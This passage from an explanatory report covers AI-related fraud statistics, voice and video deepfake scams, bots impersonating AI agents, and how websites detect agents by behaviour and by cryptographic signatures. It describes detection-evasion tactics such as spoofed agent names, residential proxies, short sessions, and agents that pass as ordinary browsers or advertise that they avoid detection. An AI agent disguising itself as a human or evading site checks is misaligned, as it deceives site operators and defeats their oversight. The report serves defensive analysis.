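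The AI-related complaints in the FBI's breakdown by crime type add up to 13,496, with $799 million in losses, rather than the full 22,364. The FBI doesn't explain the gap. Each complaint has one crime type, and the AI label is available only after somebody has chosen that type, so the breakdown should include every AI-related complaint. Because it doesn't, the AI shares for particular crimes may be too low.

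### How a complaint gets the label

The FBI applies the label when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the crime type, but the definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI.

Many victims of AI-related fraud have no reason to mention AI. A fluent text message looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment on romance-baiting mostly explained away their suspicions. The FBI accepts that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. It attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to scam compounds in Southeast Asia. If the insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT daily were typical, AI played some part in most of those losses. The $7.2 billion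 total is more than ten times the AI-related investment losses in the FBI's count.

Errors in the other direction are also likely. A scammer who reads from a script, or pastes messages from an old translation program, can sound like a chatbot. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme would meet the FBI's definition even if the criminal only pretended to have AI. The label covers 38% of losses to copyright and counterfeiting offences, a far higher share than for investment fraud. Some of those complaints may be about AI copying a person's work rather than about scams.

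A simple model shows how much these errors matter. Let s be the chance that a victim of AI-assisted crime mentions AI, and f the chance that any other complainant does. If L is the share of complaints with the label, the true share that involve AI is:

a = (L − f) / (s − f)

The share of complaints that mention AI (L) is 2.2%. If 5% of victims of AI-enabled crime mention AI (s), and 0.5% of other complainants do (f), then AI was involved in about 38% of all complaints. If s is 50% and f is 2%, the true share is less than 0.5%. Nobody has measured s or f, so the 2.2% figure is compatible with AI being involved in almost all online crime or almost none.

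The $893 million is a minimum only if few of the labels are wrong, so SecureWorld (2026) goes too far in calling it "a floor, not a ceiling". The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for unreported crimes. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), it puts the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. Multiplying by seven may account for unreported crimes, but it carries over every labelling error.

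The FBI didn't record whether complaints involved AI in earlier years, so the count can't show a trend. Next year's figure will also be hard to interpret. If the share of complaints labelled as AI-related doubles, criminals may be using more AI, or people may have read more about AI scams and become quicker to suspect one.

### Has fraud grown, and did AI cause it?

People who say AI is driving a fraud boom are claiming that fraud has grown, that criminals use AI, and that their use of AI caused the growth. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

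Reported fraud has grown in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, recorded losses of about $16 billion in 2025, up about 25%. Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026) reports that the number of complaints rose from 2.6 million to roughly 3 million. These figures only partly confirm the FBI's, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, and the FTC and FBI may count some of the same losses.

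The pattern was different in other countries. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking association UK Finance, puts British payment fraud at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4%. Australians lost A$2.18 billion, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, a statement by the ACCC, the country's competition regulator. That was 7.8% more than in 2024 but far below the A$3.1 billion that Pickr's *Australian scam losses hit over $2 billion in 2025* gives for 2022.

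| Series | Lost in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Longer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $20.9 billion | +26% | Twice the 2022 figure |
| FTC | About $16 billion | +25% | Losses also rose by 25% in 2024 |
| UK Finance | £1.28 billion | +4% | 3% below 2021 |
| ACCC | A$2.18 billion | +7.8% | 30% below the peak |

The British figures for 2026 are worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses rose 8% in the first half of the year. Muncaster's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (2026) reports that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the UK's National Fraud Database over the same months, a record for the first half of a year.

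There is also good evidence that criminals use AI from scam workers, AI companies that have banned accounts, and police investigations. This evidence doesn't depend on the FBI's label, but it doesn't give a reliable total.

The causal claim is much weaker. Even if AI caused all $893 million of the losses labelled AI-related, and no equivalent losses occurred in 2024, they would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase. AI that victims didn't notice could explain more, but the FBI's count is not evidence of that.

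The timing doesn't fit particularly well either. Losses reported to the FBI more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period. Losses took another three years to double again. So something other than chatbots was already driving rapid growth, and may still be. Takings from scams in Australia fell by almost a third after 2022, although scammers had access to the same AI tools.

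The kinds of fraud that grew are more informative. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. The real customer logs in and approves the payment, so a check on whether the visitor is human can't stop it. British losses to APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025, but the rise was very uneven:

| Type of APP fraud | Lost in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
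| Investment | £221.5m | +40% |
| Romance | £39.2m | +23% |
| Impersonating the police or a bank | £55.5m | −18% |
| Impersonating a chief executive | £5.6m | −53% |

If cloned voices were driving the growth, impersonation should have risen, but it fell. UK Finance thinks warnings to customers probably explain much of the fall in police and bank impersonation, though banks' defences may also have improved faster than the criminals' tools. Investment and romance scams did grow, and AI could reasonably be part of the reason, since language models may help most with scams that need weeks of conversation. But UK Finance points out that victims of these scams can take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases it counted in 2025 began earlier. It also says fraudulent adverts and social media posts are driving investment scams.

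American data on impersonation show how noisy such series are. The FBI reports that losses to people posing as government officials almost doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million. The FTC reports a 17% rise, from $789 million to $920 million. The two agencies' figures for the same crime differ so much that a single year's change is a poor basis for any theory of its cause.

News coverage often skips these steps. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* links the British rise to AI, but UK Finance has no category for AI. The claims about AI in its report come from a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection. Payment firms gave a more modest account in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), saying that fraud is becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally.

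Better evidence would have to come from inside the criminal operations. For example, records from a raided compound might show how many targets each worker handled and how much money they brought in, before and after the compound adopted AI.

### When a familiar voice was proof

For most of the telephone's history, recognising a voice was good evidence of who was calling, because few criminals could imitate a particular person well enough to fool that person's family or colleagues. A live video call was stronger evidence, since nobody could fake a moving face in real time. Companies rarely listed recognising a voice or face as a security measure, but employees relied on it whenever the boss rang to approve a payment.

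Voice-cloning software uses a recording of someone speaking to produce new speech in the same voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners who heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker thought they were hearing the same person about 80% of the time. Even if people always recognised the genuine voice, the likelihood ratio for a voice sounding like the right person would be only about 1/0.8, or 1.25. Listeners correctly identified cloned clips as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

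Lavan and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Listeners judged 62% of real voices and 58% of cloned voices to be human, a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. People did somewhat better against older software. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), 529 listeners identified 73% of the fake clips.

These listeners, like the judges in the Turing test, knew to look for a fake. A parent who hears a child crying on a bad phone line is in a much worse position. But the listeners mostly heard strangers, while a parent knows how the child talks and what the child would say.

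The FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses to AI-related "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. That is about 0.02% of all losses. The victim usually learns soon afterwards that the relative was safe, and so has good reason to suspect a cloned voice. Compared with the figures for chat-based fraud, this count is therefore less likely to leave out scams that used AI, but more likely to include scams that didn't. Scammers were phoning grandparents and pretending to be relatives in distress long before voice cloning, and a victim fooled by a human impersonator may prefer to believe the voice was cloned.

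The best-known video case dates from early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in London. The employee suspected a scam until joining a video call with what seemed to be the finance chief and several colleagues, and then sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake, and believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance from existing footage.

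One group of criminals had made all the faces, so the extra ones added very little evidence, even though several familiar faces feel like several independent witnesses. The employee discovered the fraud only by checking with head office. An earlier check would have prevented it.

A case in Singapore in March 2025 followed almost the same plan. Someone posing as a multinational company's chief financial officer contacted its finance director on WhatsApp and arranged a Zoom call with what looked like senior executives. The faces and voices convinced the director, who sent more than US$499,000. The director became suspicious only when the criminals asked for another US$1.4 million, and then alerted the bank and the police. The Singapore police said that they and the Hong Kong police had secured the money within days.

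### Impostors who offer to get the money back

In a recovery scam, a criminal contacts someone who has already lost money and offers to retrieve it for a fee. IC3 received 10,516 complaints about such scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. People aged 60 or over reported $541 million of those losses. The totals may include the money lost in the original scam, so victims probably lost much less to the recovery scams themselves.

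ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a scheme in which criminals posed as employees of the FBI's IC3. The FBI warned the public about IC3 impostors in April 2025 and about fake IC3 websites that September.

The real FBI also contacts victims unexpectedly. Through Operation Level Up, it identified and notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. It estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. A victim may hear from a genuine agent or an impostor, and both will know about the fraud and sound concerned. Victims who ignore every such call would miss warnings that could save them money, so they need a way to check who is calling that doesn't rely on how the caller sounds.

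### Checks that don't rely on eyes and ears

The simplest check is to hang up and call back on a number already on file or from an official website whose address the person types in, not one given in the suspicious message. This works however good the fake is, because the criminal would also have to control the real person's phone line. One way to do this is to persuade a phone company to move the number to another SIM card, but that crime is much rarer than business email compromise. The FBI received 971 complaints of it in 2025, compared with 24,768 of business email compromise.

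A bank can make the same check. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a criminal's account. The FBI had already asked the receiving bank to freeze the account over an earlier theft, so the receiving bank contacted the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the money.

Delaying payments helps because stolen money moves quickly, and a payment is easier to stop before it leaves than after it has passed through several accounts. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. That rate covers only cases where the FBI thought a freeze was worth attempting. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Delays inconvenience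 people whose payments are genuine, such as a buyer who needs to pay for a house that day, so a company or bank would do best to reserve them for large payments to new or recently changed accounts.

A second approver helps only if they check the request separately. If a fake request fools each of two people 20% of the time, and they judge it independently, it fools both 4% of the time. If the second person joins the same video call, or signs because the first has already agreed, the chance of fooling both stays close to 20%. The second approver should therefore confirm the request through another channel, even when the chief executive says the matter is secret and urgent.

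Private individuals rarely have a second person to approve their payments. Staff in British bank branches can provide a similar check by calling the police when a customer seems to be the victim of a scam, and UK Finance says this prevented losses of £58.8 million in 2025. But customers made only 1% of APP fraud payments in a branch and 79% through a mobile app, where no staff see them.

Calling back also does nothing against the scams that are growing fastest in Britain. Someone who believes in a fake investment or online partner would call the number the scammer gave them, and the scammer would answer. British banks check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account, which helps when a criminal has diverted a payment, but not when the victim means to pay the scammer. UK Finance says such customers tend to go ahead despite warnings. A delay gives a relative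 or the bank time to intervene, and they often have more than one chance, because the average romance scam in the British data involved 9.7 payments.

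## Real and false AI agents on commercial websites in autumn 2026

Criminals impersonate AI agents as well as people. Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that used the name of a popular consumer AI agent. According to *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026), every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. The security firm Cequence identified the traffic as credential stuffing. Cequence also found the opposite case at a telecom carrier, where a genuine AI agent looked like an ordinary customer's browser.

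### A password attack under an agent's name

A program usually gives its name in a header, and it can put any name there. Attackers have a reason to use a well-known agent's name because many sites let such agents in. An ordinary header doesn't prevent this, but a cryptographic signature would.

Attackers that use the names of AI agents can badly distort a count of agents. The attack on the marketplace was about one and a half times as large as all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a single scanner that used the names of 32 AI bots while it searched websites for passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files.

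Most requests under a well-known name are still genuine. In early 2026 the security firm DataDome found 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of one of Meta's bots and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT's. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of abuse, but only about 2.4% of the requests under that name were fake. However, how reliable a name is depends on what the visitor is doing. On the marketplace's sign-in page, probably hardly any of the visits under the agent's name were genuine.

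It is odd that no login succeeded. Credential stuffing works because some people reuse passwords, so attackers with a stolen list can normally get into a few accounts. If each visit tried one password, 414,210 failures in a row mean the true success rate was probably below 1 in 138,000. Either the list was very poor, or the marketplace was rejecting the requests before it checked the passwords. The attack was also unusually easy to recognise, since real customers sometimes log in successfully and look at other pages.

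### How a browser update exposed a genuine agent

The agent at the telecom carrier first appeared in September, the day after a large consumer platform launched it. Within three weeks its traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It signed in to customers' accounts, completed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), read bills and put devices in shopping carts. It presented itself as a desktop browser throughout.

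Pogorelec doesn't name the agent, but it was probably Meta's Muse. Meta launched Muse on September 8, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Cequence saw Muse use a real Chrome browser in the cloud, connect through a consumer VPN and complete multi-factor authentication for its users.

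Then a new browser version came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of the agent's traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. Customers' browsers update at different times, whereas a company that runs thousands of browsers in the cloud can update them all at once.

The version number is little help in judging any one visitor. Suppose that 15% of customers had the new version after two days, and that the site received a million customer requests a day:

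| Source | Requests a day | Share on new version | Requests on new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 15% | 150,000 |
| The agent | 25,000 | 98% | 24,500 |

Only 14% of the requests from the new version would then come from the agent. If the carrier blocked that version, it would block about six customer requests for every agent request.

A group provides much stronger evidence. If 20 visitors are unconnected customers, the chance that all of them have the new version after two days is 0.15²⁰, or about 3 in 100 million billion. If all 20 do have it, they almost certainly have something in common, such as one company that manages their browsers. The same reasoning helped researchers find coordinated channels on Telegram. A bot operator doesn't solve this problem by making each session more human-like, because the evidence is the similarity between sessions.

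The method works only after some other clue has separated the group from everyone else. In the example above, the agent's update would raise the new version's share of all the site's traffic only from 15% to 17%, which nobody would notice. Cequence might have identified the group by the network the requests came from or the date they began, but Pogorelec doesn't say.

A shared update also shows only that the same party manages the browsers. A large employer's IT department might update thousands of staff computers overnight, and those staff would look much like a fleet of agents. The signal would miss an agent such as Claude for Chrome, which runs in the user's own browser and updates with it. An operator could also hide a shared update by rolling it out gradually across its browsers.

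Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue but monitored it. That seems sensible, since blocking the traffic would mainly have inconvenienced customers who had chosen to use the agent.

### What agents do on commercial sites

In data collected from July to September 2026, the security firm Arkose Labs found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate carried no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). A site that admitted only agents with a verified identity would have turned away nearly all the legitimate ones. A missing identity is also almost useless for telling agents from people, because people don't provide one either.

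Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots. An agent's appearance was a poor guide to whether it was harmful. An agent called Instinct looked like medium or high risk in 96.8% of its sessions because it used techniques that criminals often use, but Arkose linked no session from Instinct or Muse to an attack. The evidence is weaker for Muse, which had been available for only about three weeks when the data ended.

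Most agent visits only involve reading. In a sample of 281,627 visits that Cequence examined in mid-October, 85% read pages or compared products. About one in seven went further, to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. The security firm HUMAN counted requests rather than visits. According to Rijo, 85% of the agent requests HUMAN saw in October went to product and search pages and 1.9% went to checkout. The number of checkout requests roughly doubled that month, but total agent traffic grew 2.6 times, so checkout's share fell.

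Microsoft's analytics service Clarity recorded a checkout in 25.2% of agent sessions and 14.7% of human ones, according to *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026). The agent figure is much higher than HUMAN's 1.9%, but they could both be right because Clarity's is a share of sessions and HUMAN's is a share of requests. If a quarter of sessions include one checkout request each, and the average session has 13 requests, then about 1.9% of requests go to checkout. Clarity's figure also doesn't establish that agents completed these checkouts themselves, since a person may have taken over to pay.

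Cequence, Arkose, HUMAN and DataDome sell bot detection, so they benefit if site owners believe that agents are common and hard to recognise. Their figures come from their own customers and depend on their own classifications, which outsiders can't check. If Arkose mistook a careful fraudster for a shopping assistant, it counted that session as legitimate. Its count of agents also leaves out any that it mistook for people.

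The firms' figures also differ widely. In an early count in September, HUMAN found that Muse made an average of 72% of daily agent requests. DataDome put Muse at 33% of requests from agentic browsers that month, but detected it only in the last nine days. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that another firm, Cheq, recorded a 100-fold surge in agent traffic. HUMAN's data show an eightfold rise between August and October. The finding that agents mostly read is more believable than any exact percentage, because two firms reached it separately and it makes their products seem less urgent.

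### Monitoring a whole session

A site that can't rely on names or first impressions can keep watching after the visitor arrives. Cloudflare's Precursor, which the company launched in 2026, does this for every page of a site whose owner turns it on. Elmore and Wolters describe the process:

1. Cloudflare adds a small script to each page as the page passes through its network.
2. The script records pointer movements, the timing of key presses, which part of the page is active and whether the page is visible.
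3. It sends these records to Cloudflare's servers at regular intervals.
4. Programs called evaluators look for suspicious patterns, partly by comparing one kind of record with another.
5. The results feed into the bot score, which the site owner can use to allow, challenge or block the visitor.

The comparisons in step 4 make a disguise harder to maintain. One evaluator checks that pointer activity matches the times when the page was visible. Another checks that key presses happen only while a text field is active. A bot might produce a realistic pointer path and typing rhythm but still be caught moving the pointer while the page was hidden.

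Cloudflare attaches the record to the session, so reloading the page doesn't erase it. Suspicious movements on the first page still count against a bot on the tenth, which lets weak evidence add up. Suppose a bot would be 1.5 times as likely as a person to produce the movements seen on each page. One page is weak evidence, but ten independent pages would give a ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The benefit is smaller if the pages aren't independent, for example because one person moves the mouse in the same unusual way on all of them.

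By one count soon after the launch, Precursor made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across about 73,000 sites. Lee and Elmore report that suspicious behaviour often began mid-session, so a check at login would have missed it. If a person hands over to an agent during a session, a single verdict for the whole session would also be wrong for part of it.

### Is consistent human behaviour hard to fake?

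Elmore and Wolters say "consistent human behavior over time" remains difficult to replicate. The controlled tests give this claim only limited support, because the agents in FP-Agent's test weren't trying to look human and the replayed pointer paths in Choudhary and colleagues' test left other traces of the driver. Cloudflare has not published Precursor's recall or false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how well it works against a determined impostor.

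The best evidence on determined impostors comes from the survey agent whose designer knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests. None of the tests detected it. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, which supports Cloudflare's narrower claim that imitation is expensive. At that price, a million sessions would cost over $6 million, so few criminals would use such an agent for credential stuffing, but the expense wouldn't deter an attack on a single valuable account.

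An attacker can also keep sessions short. Reloading a page doesn't clear the record, but starting a new session presumably does, because Cloudflare says it doesn't tie the data to persistent profiles. A bot that opens a new session for each password provides very little behaviour to judge. Site owners can require a challenge whenever a visitor has no session yet. That makes each new session harder to start, but it relies on the kind of one-off check that Precursor is meant to supplement.

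Precursor's script also records nothing if the visitor never runs it. In June, Cequence (2026) described agents that sent requests directly to a company's servers without using a browser, often from home internet addresses and with valid login details. Its statement that "AI agents do not run browsers" is too broad, as its own later findings about Muse show. For agents that don't use a browser, a site has to rely on network evidence and the pattern of requests. It could refuse any visitor who doesn't run the script, but this isn't practical for services meant to be used by other programs.

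### Privacy and people who move differently

A CAPTCHA tests a visitor for a few seconds, while Precursor can record their movements for as long as they use the site. Cloudflare's script records the rhythm of typing but not which keys the visitor presses. Cloudflare says it evaluates the data as aggregate patterns and doesn't show them to site owners or link them to accounts or login identities.

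These limits matter because typing rhythm can identify individuals, and some security products use it to do so. Visitors mostly have to trust Cloudflare to observe them. The company disguises the script's code and reassembles it for each page, which makes it harder for both bot developers and privacy researchers to study. Because so many sites use Cloudflare's network, a later policy change could affect a very large number of people.

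Errors are likely to affect people who use assistive technology most, including those who do move a pointer. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence without any key presses, and an eye-controlled pointer may jump across the screen. Taken literally, the rule that key presses should happen only in a text field would count against anyone who uses the Tab key to move between links. Cloudflare presumably allows for this, but its announcement doesn't mention assistive technology.

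An average error rate can hide a much higher rate among people who use assistive technology. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of a million human sessions involve assistive technology, and that a detector wrongly flags 20% of those but only 1% of the rest. It flags 4,000 sessions from the first group and 9,800 from the second. The overall false positive rate is 1.4%, which sounds acceptable, but the 2% of sessions with assistive technology account for 29% of the errors. A site owner would discover this only by testing the detector on those sessions separately. Some disabled people may also use an AI agent because a site is hard for them to operate, and they could lose access even when the detector correctly flags the agent.

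The harm also depends on what a site does with the people it flags. Lee and Elmore describe several responses that Cloudflare planned to introduce towards the end of 2026. One is to choose at random between blocking, challenging and admitting a suspected bot, so that the bot's developer can't easily learn what triggered the detector. Another is to give the bot false information, such as invented prices. A person mistaken for a bot may not realise that a price is invented, whereas a CAPTCHA would at least show them that something is wrong.

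### Judging what a session does

In both of Cequence's cases, the site could not have decided what to do just by knowing whether the visitor was human. The false agent and the agent it imitated were both programs. The agent at the telecom carrier was also a program, but it was monitoring bills for real customers. Cequence therefore advises sites to look at what a session is doing. If a visitor goes only to the sign-in page and fails to sign in every time, the site should stop it, whatever name it uses. Otherwise, the site should save extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account.

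Checking sessions only at checkout spares most people. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the human sessions it examines, it flags 9,800 out of 980,000. If it examines only the 14.7% that reach checkout (Clarity's figure), it flags about 1,440. Each of those errors is more serious, however, because it interrupts somebody who is about to pay.

A site can also respond to a single action without ending the session. One travel company blocked nearly one in five of Muse's requests and allowed the rest. Cequence sells a product that can ask account holders to confirm a sensitive change on their own device. That confirmation is better evidence than the agent's login, because Muse can complete an ordinary login by itself once its user has given it access.

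Many sites still do not block even simple bots. DataDome sent ten test bots to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites* (Rijo, 2026). These sites would probably benefit more from limiting failed login attempts than from monitoring mouse movements.

Judging actions works less well when an attacker spreads them across many sessions. In June, Cequence (2026) called residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary homes' internet connections, "the workhorse" of the attacks it sees every day. An attacker can use them to try one password from each of thousands of IP addresses. Each session then contains one failed login, as it would if a customer mistyped a password. The site can detect the attack only from the total number of failures, so it needs to look at groups of sessions as well as individual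 ones.

It is also not always clear what counts as abuse. Pogorelec reports that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days at a global consumer brand, and that about 82% of them had looked too harmless to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence itself says that the requests came from real users' AI assistants and home automation tools, but calls them a coordinated attack. Some of those users may only have connected an assistant to a device they owned, in which case the brand locked them out of their own products.

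Even an agent that only reads a site can do harm. One that checks an order's status may then copy every price in a shop's catalogue. HUMAN estimates that nearly one in five visits to a typical organisation's site in 2025 was an attempt to scrape it. Judging visitors by their actions also does little to help forums and surveys, where even a well-behaved program does damage.

The hardest cases are those in which a criminal does exactly what a customer would do. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of an agent that quickly browses products and completes a purchase. It could be a customer's shopping assistant or part of an automated fraud operation. If the purchase goes through an existing account, the shop can ask the account holder to confirm it. If the agent checks out as a guest with a stolen card, the shop has no account holder to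 ask and can't tell from the session who sent the agent.

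## Cryptographic proof of who or what is visiting

Websites have so far inferred what a visitor is from evidence that a program might imitate. They can instead ask for a digital signature, which the visitor calculates from a message using a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't feasibly produce a new one without the private key. An AI agent that types exactly like a person would still need to borrow or steal a private key to pass this check.

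Signed agents, passkeys and personhood credentials all use signatures. Each proves something narrower than "this visitor is a harmless human".

### Signed agents

A signed agent attaches a signature to its requests so that a site can verify who operates it. The main scheme is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a draft on September 1, 2026. The draft, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, sets out these steps:

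1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent signs a short list of items, including the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers: the signature, a description of what it covers and the address of the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
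5. The site checks the signature. If it is valid, the sender holds a private key that matches one published at that address.

An impostor can copy a well-known agent's name and even the address of its key, but can't produce its signature. If the popular agent in the marketplace attack had signed every request, the marketplace could have rejected all 414,210 false visits.

A signature that covers only the site's name isn't tied to a particular page or action, so anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare doesn't check for reuse, so it suggests an expiry time of about a minute. Operators can also sign the page address and the type of request, which limits what a copied signature can be used for.

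A stolen private key is a bigger problem because the scheme has no way to cancel it. The operator can only remove the matching public key from its own website, and other sites will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh their copies, which can take up to a day in the draft's example.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the operator is trustworthy. A criminal can set up a new web address, publish a key there, sign every request correctly and move to another address once sites block the first. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A signature is therefore useful mainly when the site already knows the operator's record or relies on someone who has vetted the operator. Lee explains that Cloudflare's "signed agent" category requires operators to comply with a Cloudflare policy as well as sign their requests.

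Most agents also serve many people. If one customer uses a shopping agent to test stolen cards, a site that blocks the agent's operator also blocks all of the operator's other customers. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial solution called a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The site would still depend on the operator to stop a blocked customer from opening another account.

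### Why signing doesn't expose dishonest agents

Few agents sign their requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent did. Six explicitly presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Other large companies have since started signing. Amazon signs the browser traffic of its AgentCore service, and Google signs some of its agent's requests but calls this experimental. Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around October 12, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who noticed the change, saw only "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta at the end of the month.

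Even honest operators have a reason not to sign, because, as Castle points out, a site can easily block an agent it can easily identify. When Castle tested four agents, apparently in 2025, only OpenAI's agent signed, and two of the others advertised their ability to avoid detection. Agents that work inside a customer's own browser are another gap. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that organisations may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer.

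Wang and colleagues note that malicious operators can avoid the scheme by not signing. How much a site can learn from a missing signature therefore depends on how many honest agents sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site receives 9,000 visits from people, 900 from honest agents and 100 from malicious agents, which never sign.

| Honest agents that sign | Malicious share of unsigned agent visits | Malicious share of all unsigned visits |
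|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 69% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.1% |

So few agents sign their requests today that a missing signature is almost no evidence of anything. Meunier and Major write that a site that sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". If nearly all honest agents signed, an unsigned agent would be very suspicious, but the site would first have to recognise it as an agent. A malicious agent that passes for a person would stay hidden among the 9,000 human visits however many honest agents signed, so sites would still need the behavioural and network evidence that signatures were supposed to replace.

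### Passkeys

A passkey is a cryptographic key that a device holds and its user unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. When someone registers with a site, the device creates a new pair of keys and gives the site the public one. Each login then works as follows:

1. The site sends the device a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The device asks the user to unlock the passkey.
3. The device signs the challenge, together with the address of the site, using the private key.
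4. The site checks the signature with the public key it stored at registration.

The fingerprint or face scan stays on the device. Because every challenge is new, a thief can't reuse a recorded signature. A fake bank website can't get a usable signature either, since the device signs the address of the page the user is visiting. Passkeys also prevent credential stuffing, because there is no password to steal and try elsewhere.

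Passkeys are weak evidence that a visitor is human. The site relies on the device to report that somebody unlocked the key. Many people keep passkeys in password managers, and the site usually can't verify that anyone physically touched the device. A program built for the purpose could sign the site's login challenge with nobody present.

As the Reddit case showed, one person can also use passkeys for several accounts. To limit each person to one account, a site needs someone to check that its accounts belong to different people.

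### Signing a number without seeing it

Suppose a town hall checks residents' papers and gives each resident a signed number to prove they are a person. A resident joins an anonymous forum by showing it the number. If the forum sends that number to the town hall, the town hall can look up who received it.

Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s, prevent this. The issuer signs a disguised version of the number, and the holder then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number. The example below uses small numbers, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power of 7, its private key. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power of 3, the public key, which gives back the original number.

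1. Alice picks 5 as her number and 2 as a secret disguise. She calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks Alice's papers and signs the 7. It calculates 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28.
3. Alice divides 28 by her disguise, 2, to get 14. This is a valid signature on 5.
4. Alice gives a website the pair 5 and 14. The website calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is genuine.

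Step 3 works because signing the disguised number gives (5 × 2³)⁷ = 5⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves a remainder of 2. The issuer has in effect signed 5 and multiplied the result by 2, so dividing by 2 leaves the signature on 5.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, whereas the website saw 5 and 14. Comparing their records doesn't help them. Suppose Bob sent the issuer 13 on the same day. The number 5 could have been Bob's, because 5 × 17³ also leaves 13, so Bob could have used 17 as a disguise. Each request fits the website's number equally well, and the issuer can't tell whose it was. (Real keys have hundreds of digits. With a number as small as 33, anyone could work out the private key.)

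One weakness remains. If Alice uses the same pair on two websites, they can compare notes and see that they have the same visitor.

### Personhood credentials

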